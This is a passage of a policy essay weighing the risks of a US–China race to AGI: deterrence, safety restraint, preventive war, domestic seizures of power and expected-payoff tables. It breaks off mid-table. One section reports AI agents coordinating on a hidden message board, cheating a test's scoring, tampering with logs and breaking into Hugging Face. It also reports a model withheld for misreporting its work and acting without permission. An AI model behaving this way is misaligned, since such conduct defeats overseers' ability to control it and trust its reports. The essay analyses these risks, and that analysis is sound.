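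The United States and China know a good deal about each other's AI, because CAISI and Epoch AI publish measurements of released models. Whether this makes the race safer depends on how much a lead of seven or eight months is worth. If the two states believe that a few months will decide who dominates the world, knowing that the rival is close is dangerous, because it gives them a strong reason to cut corners on safety. They have much less reason to do so if they agree with Fearon that nuclear deterrence would survive such a lead.

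Both effects occurred during the Cold War. In the late 1950s Soviet leaders boasted about their long-range missiles and kept the real numbers secret, and the US Air Force estimated that they might have hundreds as early as 1959. The United States hurried to catch up. By 1961, when it learned the truth, it had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Sputnik, by contrast, was a public success that showed the Americans how close the contest was, and President Eisenhower responded by giving new priority to a satellite project he had neglected. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their model, so the cases can't confirm it. Neither case involved a technology that might escape its makers' control.

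The basic model fits AI better when it is extended so that the loser's safety level also affects the chance of disaster, because a country that comes second will probably go on to build its own AGI. In this version, both states invest less in safety, since each bears the full burden of its own precautions but shares the benefit with its rival.

### Safety has to stay ahead of capability

These models reduce safety to a single number. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who now works at Anthropic, describes more fully what a developer has to do. The developer's capability frontier is the most powerful AI it has built so far, and its safety range extends up to the most powerful AI it could build safely. The developer is safe as long as the frontier stays within the range. This requires safety progress to extend the range, good risk evaluation to find where the range ends, and what Carlsmith calls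 capability restraint, the ability to stop before crossing that limit.

Carlsmith compares developing AI to exploring a dark cave where patches of slime release poison gas when touched. Explorers can melt the slime with a heat lamp (safety research) and look for it with a weak torch (evaluation), but neither will save them if they can't stop walking (pause development) when they need to.

Racing damages restraint most, and less restraint makes other safety work less useful. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that much safety research consists of evaluation, such as tests for deception or audits for hidden aims. A developer gains little from learning that a model is unsafe if competition keeps it from holding the model back. AI control, a set of techniques for preventing harm even from a model with bad goals, is also less useful without restraint, because most researchers expect these techniques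 to work only up to a certain level of capability. Evaluation keeps some value because a racing developer can still make quick repairs, but it loses the most value when the fault is serious and nobody knows how to fix it.

Racing also leaves less time for safety research on each generation of models. A state might replace its best models once a year under restraint and every six months in a race. If 1,000 people work on safety and AI becomes dangerous after three generations, they will have had 3,000 person-years to prepare under restraint, but only 1,500 in the race. The state could make up the difference by hiring another 1,000 people, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect fierce competition to draw both people and AI systems away from safety and towards making models more capable.

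This argument is weaker than the arithmetic makes it look, because it assumes that whatever speeds up AI doesn't speed up safety research. That is right if the extra speed comes from skipping tests. If it comes from more chips and from AI that does research, safety researchers could use the same chips and AI, and might do a year's work in six months. The loss would then be limited to work that more resources can't speed up, such as investigating an accident. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, acknowledges that a full investigation into why an AI agent misbehaved could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A developer with six months between models would have to find and test a remedy in the time that remained.

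Laws and treaties are even harder to speed up. Legislators have to draft and debate a law, officials have to learn how to enforce it, and rival governments have to agree on what a treaty forbids. Racing governments also have reasons to keep their research secret, which makes it harder for legislators and the public to know what needs regulating. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think AI can help people deliberate, but that progress in machine learning can't do the deliberating for them.

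Technical work alone cannot prevent some ways of losing control. Even if every AI system did what its users wanted, companies and armies might hand over one decision after another because their competitors do, until people no longer direct the institutions they depend on. Slowing down would give governments more time to prevent this, but they often act only when a danger is obvious, and the extra years would do little good if legislators spent them waiting.

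### Whether faster progress makes research safer

Supporters of racing reply that safety research needs powerful models to study. They are at least partly right, but researchers also need time to study those models, and a race leaves them less time even though it gives them access sooner. The argument also doesn't require a state to win the race, because its researchers could learn from a strong model that someone else had published.

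The claim that AI can do safety research is more important. *The Checklist*, an essay on safety work at Anthropic, suggests that if adequate safeguards exist for the most powerful systems, it will probably be because AI greatly sped up safety research beforehand. Carlsmith also thinks automated safety research is essential, because human researchers are too few and too slow. In *AI for AI safety*, he describes a "sweet spot" in which AI is capable enough to improve safety radically but not yet enough to disempower humanity. He doubts it will last long, if anyone reaches it at all.

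If there is such a sweet spot, a sensible developer would move towards it fairly quickly and then stay there as long as possible. A race allows the developer to move quickly but not to stay, because a developer that stops to use its AI for safety research risks losing to one that uses its AI to build a stronger model. As Carlsmith notes in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, the time available for research still matters even if AIs do all of the work.

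Safety research may also be harder to automate than capabilities research. A reader of Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research* objected that developers can judge progress in capability by fairly objective measures, such as revenue, but must rely on fallible human judgement to tell whether a system is aligned. Developers who fail to make AI more capable usually lose some money and can try again, but they may get no second chance if they fail to align a very powerful system. If the objection is right, AI that speeds up all research will still widen the gap between capability and safety.

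### Whether a careful leader lowers the risk

Another defence of racing is that somebody will build AGI anyway, so the most careful developer should get there first. In an example with invented numbers, Carlsmith puts the chance of extinction at 50 percent if your country rushes to build superintelligence first, 60 percent if a less careful rival does, and 10 percent if neither rushes. Rushing therefore lowers the risk by 10 percentage points if the rival would rush whatever you do, but raises it by 40 if the rival would have waited.

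Even in the favourable case, a lead of seven months allows at most seven months of extra safety work, and only if the leader is willing to use up the whole lead. A country that gained those months by skimping on safety may need them just to do the safety work it skipped. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, more capable states choose more safety when each knows only its own strength, which supports the idea of a careful leader. But when both states know each other's strength and the gap is small, the leader cuts corners too.

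The risk also depends on how the rival responds to being behind. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, an analysis of risky technology races by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, finds that if the two sides are only moderately hostile, the one behind doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up. In that case, a clear American lead would make China more cautious. But Emery-Xu and colleagues report that in an earlier version of the analysis, a wider gap raised the risk when hostility was high. So the leader can't rely on its lead to restrain a rival that expects defeat to be intolerable.

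The greatest difficulty is that a careful leader doesn't prevent a careless rival from building the same thing a year later. If the careful country takes a 50 percent risk and the rival then takes an independent 60 percent risk, the total risk is 80 percent. The total could be lower if the risks overlap, for instance because both countries rely on the same flawed technique, or if the leader's AI helps defend against the rival's. Still, the leader's care reliably lowers the total only if winning also lets it stop others or persuade them to accept its standards. Stopping a nuclear power by force would take something close to a decisive strategic advantage, which a seven-month lead is unlikely to provide.

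### OpenAI's two setbacks in 2026

In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Two METR employees and a Redwood Research researcher spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a hack that lasted several days and that the agents coordinated on an unsanctioned message board. According to a summary by Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation used the board between July 7 and 13. They had been solving problems in a test called ExploitGym, found a way to cheat within four hours, and then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept their cheats. They also tried to tamper with logs.

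METR counted more than 70,000 messages and found that 700 agents took part in the attack, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. The agents were apparently trying to learn how the scoring system worked.

The agents acted together against their developer's intentions, across barriers meant to keep them apart. The attack ended, so it wasn't a full loss of control, in which nobody can stop the AI, but it is strong evidence that at least one leading company's capability frontier had moved outside its safety range. It is also a worrying sign for automated safety research, because agents that work so hard to deceive a scoring system might also deceive the people who check their research.

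The Hugging Face attack is much weaker evidence about the effect of competition. None of these accounts shows that OpenAI skipped a precaution because it feared a rival, so an adviser should raise the estimate of the overall risk more than the estimate of what racing adds. A supporter of racing can fairly reply that researchers learned about this behaviour only because such capable agents existed. That lesson is useful if developers have time to act on it. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, another investigator called the attack a major warning shot and thought it might be the last.

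OpenAI's other setback is better news. On September 28 the company confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Zeff (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the model was better than its predecessors at completing difficult tasks without help. But it was less honest than its immediate predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and more likely to continue without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

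A company facing intense commercial competition ran alignment tests, disliked the results and held back a more capable product. Its evaluations still influenced its decision despite the competition, which is evidence against the claim that rivalry makes restraint impossible.

However, OpenAI may have given up fairly little by shelving the model. It had released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month (IANS, *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests*, 2026), so it still had a new model to sell. Amodei and Altman had also just called for a slower pace, which suggests that the pressure to keep up was weaker than it would be in an all-out race between states. OpenAI also declined to release a model, which is easier than declining to build one, and Zeff reported that it would turn to the safety of later models, which it expected to be even more capable. A government that believed its survival was at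 stake would find it harder to stop.

GPT-6.1 Astra is also a reason to doubt that safety mostly follows progress in the models, because its capability went up while its honesty and obedience went down. One model can't establish a trend, but this case shows that a more capable model isn't necessarily safer.

### From the total risk to the added risk

Estimates of the total risk are too far apart to be much help. In an older essay on the blog Cold Takes, the estimates cited for the risk from misaligned AI ranged from about 1 percent to about 99 percent. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum wrote in 2025 that the difficulty of the technical problem was still hotly disputed, and that decisive evidence would not be available until sufficiently capable systems existed. Carlsmith finds it "disturbingly plausible" that the problem is extremely hard, but is not sure.

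The total risk can be high even if racing adds little to it. If AI is easy to control, even a hasty developer will probably succeed. If learning to control it would take 50 years, holding back for two years won't help much. Racing adds the most risk when the problem is moderately hard, so that careful developers would usually solve it but hurried ones often wouldn't. An adviser can therefore estimate the added risk at each level of difficulty and average the estimates, weighting each by how likely that level is, as in this example with invented numbers.

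| How hard AI is to control | Chance that this is so | Risk with restraint | Risk in a race | Added by racing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 40% | 1% | 2% | 1 point |
| Middling | 40% | 10% | 30% | 20 points |
| Extremely hard | 20% | 90% | 95% | 5 points |
| Weighted average | | 22.4% | 31.8% | 9.4 points |

Most of the 9.4 points come from the middle row. Someone convinced that the problem is extremely hard would estimate a far higher total risk, but would estimate that racing adds only 5 points to it. That second estimate would be higher if restraint could last for decades, because even a very hard problem might be solved in that time.

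The evidence from 2026 makes the top row look less likely, since a leading company had trouble keeping agents honest and within their instructions. It doesn't show whether the problem is moderately or extremely hard. Moving 20 percentage points of probability from the top row to the middle one would raise the estimated added risk from 9.4 points to 13.2.

These figures assume that the state's choice determines how fast everyone moves. If a rival keeps racing, holding back avoids only part of the added risk, just as one team's caution in Armstrong's model removed 6 points out of 50. That part is probably larger for the United States than for China, because the country in front determines how soon the most powerful systems exist, and its progress also speeds up everyone else's through theft, distillation and open models.

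## Estimating the risk of war and of a seizure of power at home

A state that is losing a race to AGI can try to catch up, accept second place or use force to stop the leader. Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who accepts the case for racing should expect force. If AGI can disarm a nuclear power, a rival that lets the United States finish first will lose the ability to retaliate that protects its independence. No court or treaty could then hold the United States to a promise not to exploit its advantage. The rival's weapons still work today, so it has a reason to launch a preventive attack before the United States gains that advantage.

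The rival could use cyberattacks or conventional missiles against data centres and chip factories, hoping to remove the American lead and keep the fighting limited. Katzke and Futerman concede that an all-out nuclear war would be about as bad for the rival as an American victory. But the United States would also want to avoid a nuclear exchange, so the rival might judge escalation a smaller danger than waiting.

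### Why a promise may not be enough

War destroys lives and wealth that the two sides could have kept, so rational governments should usually prefer a bargain. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) gives two main reasons why they might still fight. Each side may hide or exaggerate its strength and resolve, so that they disagree about what a fair bargain would be. Or one side may be unable to make a credible promise to keep the bargain.

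Suppose two states dispute territory and influence worth 100 in total. A war would do 15 worth of damage to each, and each has an even chance of winning. Each expects 50 − 15 = 35 from fighting, so both prefer any peaceful division that gives them more than 35. Now suppose AGI will raise one state's chance of winning to 95 percent next year. That state will then expect 80 from a war and won't settle for less. Its rival can hope for at most 20 if it waits, but expects 35 if it fights now.

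Both would do better with a lasting promise to keep 50 each. But the stronger state could get 80 next year by breaking the promise, and as Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains, both sides know in advance that such a guarantee would be worthless. In this example, war becomes unavoidable when the chance of winning shifts by more than 30 percentage points, which matches the two sides' combined losses from fighting. A smaller shift leaves room for a deal. Powell (2006) showed that large, rapid shifts in power are the common cause of preventive wars and of several other wars that governments fail to avoid by bargaining.

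Nuclear weapons change the result. If a war would do 60 units of damage to each side, the rival expects −10 from fighting today, so even a very bad settlement is better. It would attack only if it considered subjugation even worse than such a war, or believed it could keep the war limited.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States might promise never to use an AI advantage to threaten a rival's survival. A state that breaks a public pledge loses some of its reputation, but a state that dominates the world has little need of a reputation, and its voters may not punish it for deceiving an adversary. Spending money on reassurance in advance doesn't help much either. An aggressive state would pay just as readily as a peaceful one, because it has even more to gain from being left alone until it is ready.

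Patell and Guest think a more promising option is a deposit that the United States would forfeit if it broke its promise, though the deposit would have to be worth more than domination. Developers might also build AI that refuses to help subjugate other countries, but nobody yet knows how to make such refusals reliable, and the rival would have to be sure that no secret system existed without them. Even a sincere promise from one president is little evidence of what the next will do.

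However, the promise doesn't have to be perfect. Patell and Guest note that a rival may doubt whether AI can give a decisive advantage, whether the United States will get one, and whether it would use it. If the rival puts each of these at 50 percent, it would estimate a 12.5 percent chance of being subjugated. A modest gain in trust might then be enough to keep it from attacking. The reassurance also has to last only until the rival catches up.

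### Three ways to race without provoking an attack

Katzke and Futerman see only three conditions under which a state could race without a serious risk of war, and they think each one either does not hold or removes the reason to race.

The rival might not realise what AGI could do, but then it wouldn't be racing for the power AGI would bring, and the case for racing depends on a rival that wants that power. A state might still race now because it believes its rival will recognise AGI's potential later. It would then have to keep quiet about its aims, and American advocates of racing have stated theirs publicly. Amodei has expressed hope for an "eternal 1991", and the congressional commission has called for a new Manhattan Project.

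Katzke and Futerman think the project is unlikely to stay secret, because a foreign intelligence service could watch its energy use, construction, supply chains and the movements of researchers. Even the Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union. The AI's abilities are harder to observe. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that nobody can count AI as they count missiles, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. A rival might therefore know that a project exists without knowing how close it is to success, and assume the worst.

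Finally, the rival might expect to win and so have no reason to attack. But it will expect to win only if the race is very close, in which case the leader can't be confident of victory and has no time to spare for safety.

Espionage creates a similar problem. If the rival can steal the leader's models, it can keep up without a war, but the leader gains little from its effort. If security is good enough to prevent theft, the rival has more reason to use force. Strict security may also concentrate the work in a few places, which would make a single strike more damaging.

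Karl Mueller, a contributor to Kreps and colleagues' RAND collection, suggests another way war might be avoided. China might be content to let the United States reach AGI first, expecting to copy the technology and use it better. It would then not want to attack the laboratories it was learning from. But a government can be content with second place only if it expects to survive, and if coming second is safe for China, it is probably safe for the United States too.

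### How likely an attack is

RAND researchers who have studied preventive attack think it is unlikely. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) developed a framework of the pressures that might lead states to attack. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, considered three scenarios and found the probability of war low in absolute terms. It also found that states were more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. The United States might therefore start a war after winning the race, to stop China from catching up.

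Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that a rival would attack the country leading the race. Officials who have never seen superintelligence may dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop an AI programme, and a missile strike would mean attacking a nuclear power over work that looks harmless. But they add that the United States was willing to risk nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and that a government might take a similar risk if it could see an intelligence explosion under way in the other country.

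Past cases also suggest that an attacker would be cautious. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. None of the three target countries had nuclear weapons. The United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, and the Soviet Union considered it in 1969, when China had already tested a bomb, but neither attacked. Both the United States and China now have large arsenals, so an attack on either would be much more dangerous. But none of those earlier programmes threatened to give its owner control of the world, so potential attackers had less to fear from waiting.

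A rival's willingness to attack depends heavily on how likely it thinks subjugation is. Suppose it considers subjugation and nuclear war equally bad, and thinks an attack would halve its chance of being subjugated. If it puts that chance at 5 percent, attacking lowers the chance by 2.5 percentage points and is worthwhile only if the risk of nuclear war is smaller than that. If it puts the chance at 60 percent, attacking lowers the chance by 30 points, and the rival could rationally accept a risk of nuclear war of almost 30 percent.

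This calculation depends on how likely rival leaders think subjugation is, not on the true chance. Fearon may be right that nuclear deterrence will survive AGI, but that prevents war only if leaders in Beijing and Moscow believe it. Import AI, a newsletter on AI research, describes a dilemma, because telling officials how powerful AI may become could itself make an attack more likely. Leaders may also misread what private companies do. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military writers treated Google DeepMind's success at the board game Go as an extension of American state power.

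War games give some idea of how people reason in this position. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), by Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues, draws on facilitators' experience of a game in which players act as governments and AI companies, run 43 times over four years. Katzke and Futerman report that the states in second place regularly ended up in direct military conflict. Gruetzemacher and colleagues' explanation is that the losers would probably feel justified in attacking, because no existing treaty would protect their autonomy once the leader deployed its AI.

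These games show that ordinary players readily see the motive for an attack, but they are much weaker evidence of how often real governments would act on it. The findings come from facilitators' observations, with no comparison group, and players who start a war don't suffer its losses. The game also assumes transformative AI, while real leaders would have to decide whether to believe in it.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that beliefs had a similar effect in RAND exercises about the US government's response to AGI. Participants who thought AGI would reward the first mover recommended a more aggressive response, which would have required the government to bypass its usual procedures.

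### Nuclear forces in a crisis

A race could also lead to nuclear war even if nobody decides to attack an AI programme. Faster progress in military AI could make hidden weapons easier to find, threaten the systems commanders use to control them, and leave leaders less time to think.

Fearon doubts that AI could find and destroy every submarine and mobile launcher, but Rendall and colleagues warn that even the fear of losing them could make states quick to fire in a crisis. Fearon thinks a planned first strike is unlikely even if AI makes one more likely to succeed. He is more worried about a crisis in which each side fears that the other will strike first. Some remedies would also be dangerous. For instance, a government that fears interference with its missiles could program them before launch so that they need no further contact.

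Hidden cyberattacks on command systems might lead a government to enter a confrontation without knowing that its forces no longer work properly. Both sides might then expect to win, which is the problem of hidden strength in Fearon's theory of war. Fearon himself suggests that if neither side can trust its own systems, both may become more reluctant to start anything complicated, which could mildly favor peace.

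Automation could also leave leaders almost no time to decide. In the same RAND collection, Miles Brundage describes a "flash war", modelled on the stock market's flash crash of 2010, in which automated systems react to each other and cause great damage before people can intervene. The presidents of the United States and China agreed in 2024 that humans should control nuclear weapons, but Rendall and colleagues are unsure that every nuclear power would respect such a limit. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system was an early step towards automatic retaliation, which a weaker state that is falling behind may find attractive.

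Mueller replies that strong historical evidence contradicts the idea that wars start by accident. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) also predicts with confidence that AI won't start a nuclear war anytime soon. But past wars began with human decisions, so they are weak evidence about forces that react faster than humans do. Much of this danger depends on how armies use AI rather than on who reaches AGI first, and even a racing state could keep AI out of launch decisions. This would be harder if the state believed its rival had gained several minutes by automating its own launch decisions.

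Taiwan is a more familiar place for a war to start. It produces a large share of the world's advanced chips, and China claims it. Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to make a crisis there more likely to turn into a war, because the race makes control of Taiwan's chip factories more valuable to both sides.

### Whether a faster race would be safer

Sarah Kreps argues in the RAND collection that reaching AGI quickly could make war less likely. In Kreps's view, the most dangerous time is the long period before AGI, when governments know that something important is coming but can't tell how far their rivals have got. The United States and the Soviet Union were similarly uncertain about each other between 1945 and 1962, and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. AGI could also help governments understand a crisis, for example by simulating how a blockade might escalate. If rivals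 used comparable simulations, they would be less likely to misread each other.

If the uncertain period brings a 1 percent risk of war each year, the total risk is about 18 percent over 20 years and about 5 percent over five. Shortening the period from 20 years to five therefore makes war less likely unless moving faster raises the annual risk to nearly 4 percent.

Powell's work suggests that a rapid shift in power is more dangerous than a gradual one. A gradual shift leaves time for bargaining and countermeasures, while the same shift within a year gives the losing side a much stronger reason to attack. Faster progress could therefore reduce the danger from uncertainty but worsen the commitment problem, which is the danger that the leader will break its promises. If Fearon is right that AGI won't let anyone dominate a nuclear power, the leader has little to promise and Kreps's argument is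 convincing, but states also have little reason to race. Anyone who expects AGI to bring domination has to take the commitment problem more seriously.

Kreps's argument also requires the major governments to see how well each other's models perform and how much computing power went into training them. A state that hopes for a decisive advantage has good reason to hide both, and Kreps acknowledges that a government that reveals its progress may lose ground to one that doesn't. Kreps also assumed that AGI was 15 to 30 years away. If it is only three to five years away, as Hassabis predicted, speed brings less benefit because much less of the uncertain period remains to shorten.

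An adviser can estimate the risk of preventive attack from the rival's beliefs. Suppose racing raises the chance that a rival's leaders come to expect subjugation from 5 to 25 percent, and that leaders who expect it have a 10 percent chance of attacking. The chance of an attack then rises from 0.5 to 2.5 percent. If a fifth of attacks led to nuclear war, racing would add 0.4 percentage points to the risk of nuclear war. These numbers are invented, and they leave out wars that begin over Taiwan or through automated escalation, which need separate estimates. They are compatible with RAND's view that war is unlikely, but an extra 0.4 points is still a serious risk when nuclear war is as bad as the subjugation that racing is supposed to prevent.

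### Who would control the winning system

Even winning the race without a war could end constitutional government at home. Katzke and Futerman point out that whoever controls an AI able to defeat foreign armies would also have a decisive advantage over everyone else in the country. Whoever controls it might be a single company, project leader or part of the security services. Courts could rule against them and voters could reject them, but those decisions would only have effect if somebody could enforce them.

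At present a would-be dictator needs many people to cooperate, and they can refuse. The Soviet coup of August 1991 failed partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament building. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, considers how AI could remove this obstacle. As Fearon summarises it in Kreps and colleagues' collection, the leaders of AI projects, heads of state or military officers could create an AI workforce loyal only to them. This loyalty might be hard to detect, and the AI might control armies of robots and drones.

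Solving the loss-of-control problem would not prevent a seizure of power at home and could make one easier, because an AI that reliably does what its operators want would help them seize power if they told it to. Katzke and Futerman therefore think an AI would need moral or constitutional principles that override its operators' orders, just as soldiers should refuse illegal ones. But somebody has to choose those principles, and if the choice is bad, an AI that its operators can't redirect is harder to correct. Patell and Guest see the same difficulty in any attempt to make an AI permanently respect other countries.

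Racing makes these problems harder to solve because it favours speed and secrecy. Legislators can't supervise a project they don't know about, and the RAND exercises suggest that officials who believe in a first-mover advantage will want to bypass normal procedures. Harry Truman learned the details of the Manhattan Project only after becoming president. That project didn't lead to a coup, and Congress put atomic energy under civilian control in 1946. But an atomic bomb is of little use for governing a country, while AGI could replace many of the officials and soldiers a government needs.

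The risk of a seizure of power also depends on how the race is organized. If several companies compete and the government buys from all of them, no single group has the only powerful system. A single national project would be easier to protect from spies but also easier for a few people to capture. A state worried about its constitution might therefore accept the weaker security of using several companies, or require several branches of government to approve any important use of the system.

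The table adds this risk to the earlier illustrative estimate of the prize. The added figures are invented and put the chance that the people in control seize power once the state dominates the world at 25 percent, rising to 40 percent with haste and secrecy.

| | Holding back | Racing |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a rival subjugates the state | 20% | 12% |
| Chance that the state dominates | 20% | 28% |
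| Chance of a seizure of power if it dominates | 25% | 40% |
| Overall chance of a seizure of power | 5% | 11.2% |
| Chance of subjugation or a seizure of power | 25% | 23.2% |

Racing reduces the risk of foreign subjugation by 8 percentage points, but it reduces the combined risk of losing self-government by only 1.8. The table probably understates the domestic danger, because it counts seizures of power only after world domination. Domestic opponents have no nuclear weapons, so an AI that could never disarm China might still overpower them. Fearon's argument about deterrence is therefore much less reassuring about a coup than about foreign conquest.

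### Whether self-interest includes the constitution

If a state's self-interest means only surviving as an independent power, a seizure of power at home might not harm it, because the country would keep its borders and army under a different ruler. An adviser who takes this view can ignore the last two rows of the table.

But many supporters of racing, as Katzke and Futerman note, want to defend liberal democracy as well as independence. Someone who fears Chinese domination because it would end free elections has to count an American dictatorship as a similar loss. Suppose an adviser values subjugation at −100, of which −60 is for the loss of self-government and −40 is for foreign rule. A seizure of power at home is then worth −60. In the table, racing gains 8 by making subjugation less likely and loses about 3.7 by making a seizure of power more likely, which cancels nearly half the defensive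 benefit.

Security and prosperity may suffer as well. A ruler who doesn't need the people's work, taxes or consent has less reason to look after them. Rivals would have more to fear from a country in which no court or legislature could stop its leader from breaking a promise, so losing these checks could worsen the commitment problem. A seizure of power is a risk in China as well as in the United States. The Communist Party has no elections to lose, but whoever controls the country's most powerful AI could overthrow its leaders.

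The people who decide whether to race may not share the state's interest. A president or company head who expects to control the winning system has less to fear from a seizure of power than other citizens do, so they might support a race that is bad for the country.

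## Weighing gains against risks in one table

Several small risks can add up to a large one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five ways in which AGI could cause a catastrophe, meaning at least 100 million deaths or something comparably bad. These are a takeover by misaligned AI, misuse of AI by its owners, preventive war, a gradual handover of power to AI, and a series of disruptions that ends in the collapse of society. If a race gives each a 5 percent chance and they are independent, the chance of avoiding all five is 0.95 to the fifth power, or about 77 percent, which leaves about a 23 percent chance of at least one catastrophe.

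Most of that total risk might exist even without a race, and so would not count against racing. If each risk would still be 3 percent under restraint, the total would be about 14 percent, and racing would add 8.5 percentage points.

Whether the five risks are independent matters less than it might seem. The total would range from 5 percent if the catastrophes could only happen together to 25 percent if no two could. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that rejecting one risk gives little reason to reject the others. Some may even be inversely related, since evidence that AI reliably obeys its owners makes an AI takeover less likely but misuse more likely. All five depend on AI becoming far more capable, but anyone who wants to race for AGI already expects that.

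This sum treats every catastrophe as equally bad for the state. An adviser who thinks some are worse has to multiply each probability by the size of its loss before adding the results.

### Building first or letting China build

In Katzke and Futerman's example, the United States is close to building superintelligence and considers subjugation as bad as extinction. It goes ahead because it prefers a 10 percent risk of losing control to a 20 percent risk that China builds superintelligence first.

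The example includes only one danger of building. If building also adds 6 percentage points of risk from war and 5 from a seizure of power at home, the total rises to 21 percent and the government should not build. Any addition of more than 10 points reverses the decision, provided that war and a seizure of power are as bad as the other outcomes.

The example also begins near the end of the race, when most of the danger of a preventive attack has passed. A government deciding whether to start racing has to count the risks it would run before reaching that point. Its rival would also have several more years to catch up, which might push the 20 percent higher.

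Treating subjugation as equal to extinction makes a large difference. Katzke and Futerman take this assumption from defensive realism, which regards both as worst cases. They quote Nathan Sears, who argued that any threat to humanity must also threaten every nation's survival, since no state can outlast the human race. They agree but argue that a state may still accept a small risk of extinction to escape a larger risk of subjugation. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say in a footnote that extinction may be substantially worse than a rival's dominance, but they leave this out of their payoffs.

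Even a purely self-interested state has reasons to think extinction is worse than subjugation. A subjugated country keeps most of its people and may recover its independence, as Poland did in 1918 after losing it in 1795. Supporters of racing can answer that a ruler with superintelligence might never lose power, but even permanent subjugation could leave people alive and fairly prosperous.

Suppose extinction counts as a loss of 100 and China would also have a 10 percent chance of losing control. The 20 percent risk from refraining then splits into a 2 percent risk of extinction and an 18 percent risk of subjugation. If subjugation counts as a loss of 70, the expected loss is 10 from building and 14.6 from refraining, so less than 5 points of added risk from building would reverse the decision. If subjugation counts as 50, the expected loss from refraining is 11, and one added point would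 make the choices equal. If it counts as less than about 44, the United States should refrain even if building adds no risk of war or a seizure of power. A more careless rival strengthens the case for building. If China had a 30 percent chance of losing control, the threshold would fall to about 29.

### One sheet for the earlier estimates

The table uses the earlier illustrative estimates. Racing raises a state's chance of finishing first from 50 to 70 percent. If the first to finish keeps control of its AGI, it has a 50 percent chance of gaining a lead large enough to dominate. The risk that somebody loses control is 22.4 percent under restraint and 31.8 percent in a race. A seizure of power follows domination in 25 percent of cases under restraint and in 40 percent after a race. A world that nobody dominates has a value of 0.

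| Outcome | Value | Chance if the state holds back | Chance if it races | Effect of racing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The state dominates | +100 | 19.4% | 23.9% | +4.5 |
| A rival subjugates it | −100 | 19.4% | 10.2% | +9.2 |
| Somebody loses control of AGI | −100 | 22.4% | 31.8% | −9.4 |
| Somebody seizes power at home | −60 | 4.9% | 9.5% | −2.8 |
| A preventive attack leads to nuclear war | −100 | 0.1% | 0.5% | −0.4 |
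| Total | | | | about +1 |

On these numbers racing is slightly better, but changing one assumption can reverse this. If losing control is twice as bad as subjugation, the total falls to about −8. If the state wants only to be safe and puts no value on dominating others, the total falls to about −3. If Fearon is right about nuclear deterrence and the winner has only a 10 percent chance of a large enough lead, it falls to nearly −8.

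Other assumptions favour racing just as clearly. If AI is easy to control, so that the risk is 1 percent under restraint and 2 percent in a race, the total rises to about +14. Someone who holds this view and also expects AGI to overcome nuclear deterrence has good reason to race, even after counting a higher risk of dictatorship at home. Much of the disagreement between supporters and critics of racing is therefore about how hard AI is to control and how large a lead the winner would gain.

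The table leaves out the cost of building AGI. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which models AGI as an investment that either side can make at any time, subtracts this cost from the leader's payoff, along with the expected loss from a catastrophe. For a great power, the cost is probably small compared with the risk of extinction or subjugation. It matters more if AGI brings no decisive advantage, because then the main benefit of racing is economic.

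The sheet also assumes that if the state slows down, the whole field does too. If a rival raced anyway, more of the danger would remain, so the adviser needs a table that includes the rival's choice.

### When racing is the dominant strategy

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) derive such a table in their RAND report, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. In their model, two identical countries choose at the same time between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that neglects safety, and exactly one of them will develop AGI.

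The country that develops AGI first receives a payoff of A, and the other receives B, which includes the benefits of adopting AGI later. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country still comes first with probability x, less than 0.5. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by c to account for the greater danger of misuse, loss of control or war.

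Two countries at the baseline pace can each expect 0.5A + 0.5B. A country that accelerates alone can expect (1 − x)A + xB − c. Its gain from accelerating is therefore (0.5 − x)(A − B) − c, where 0.5 − x is the extra chance of coming first and A − B is how much better it is to come first than second. The country is better off accelerating alone if (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c.

If the rival is already accelerating, both countries bear c whether or not the other accelerates too, so c doesn't affect the decision. Accelerating then gains the country (0.5 − x)(A − B), which is positive as long as coming first is better than coming second. So if a country also gains by accelerating alone, accelerating is its dominant strategy.

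With A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.3, the gain before counting the added danger is 0.2 × 80 = 16. These are one country's expected payoffs for two values of c:

| | c = 10 | c = 25 |
|---|---|---|
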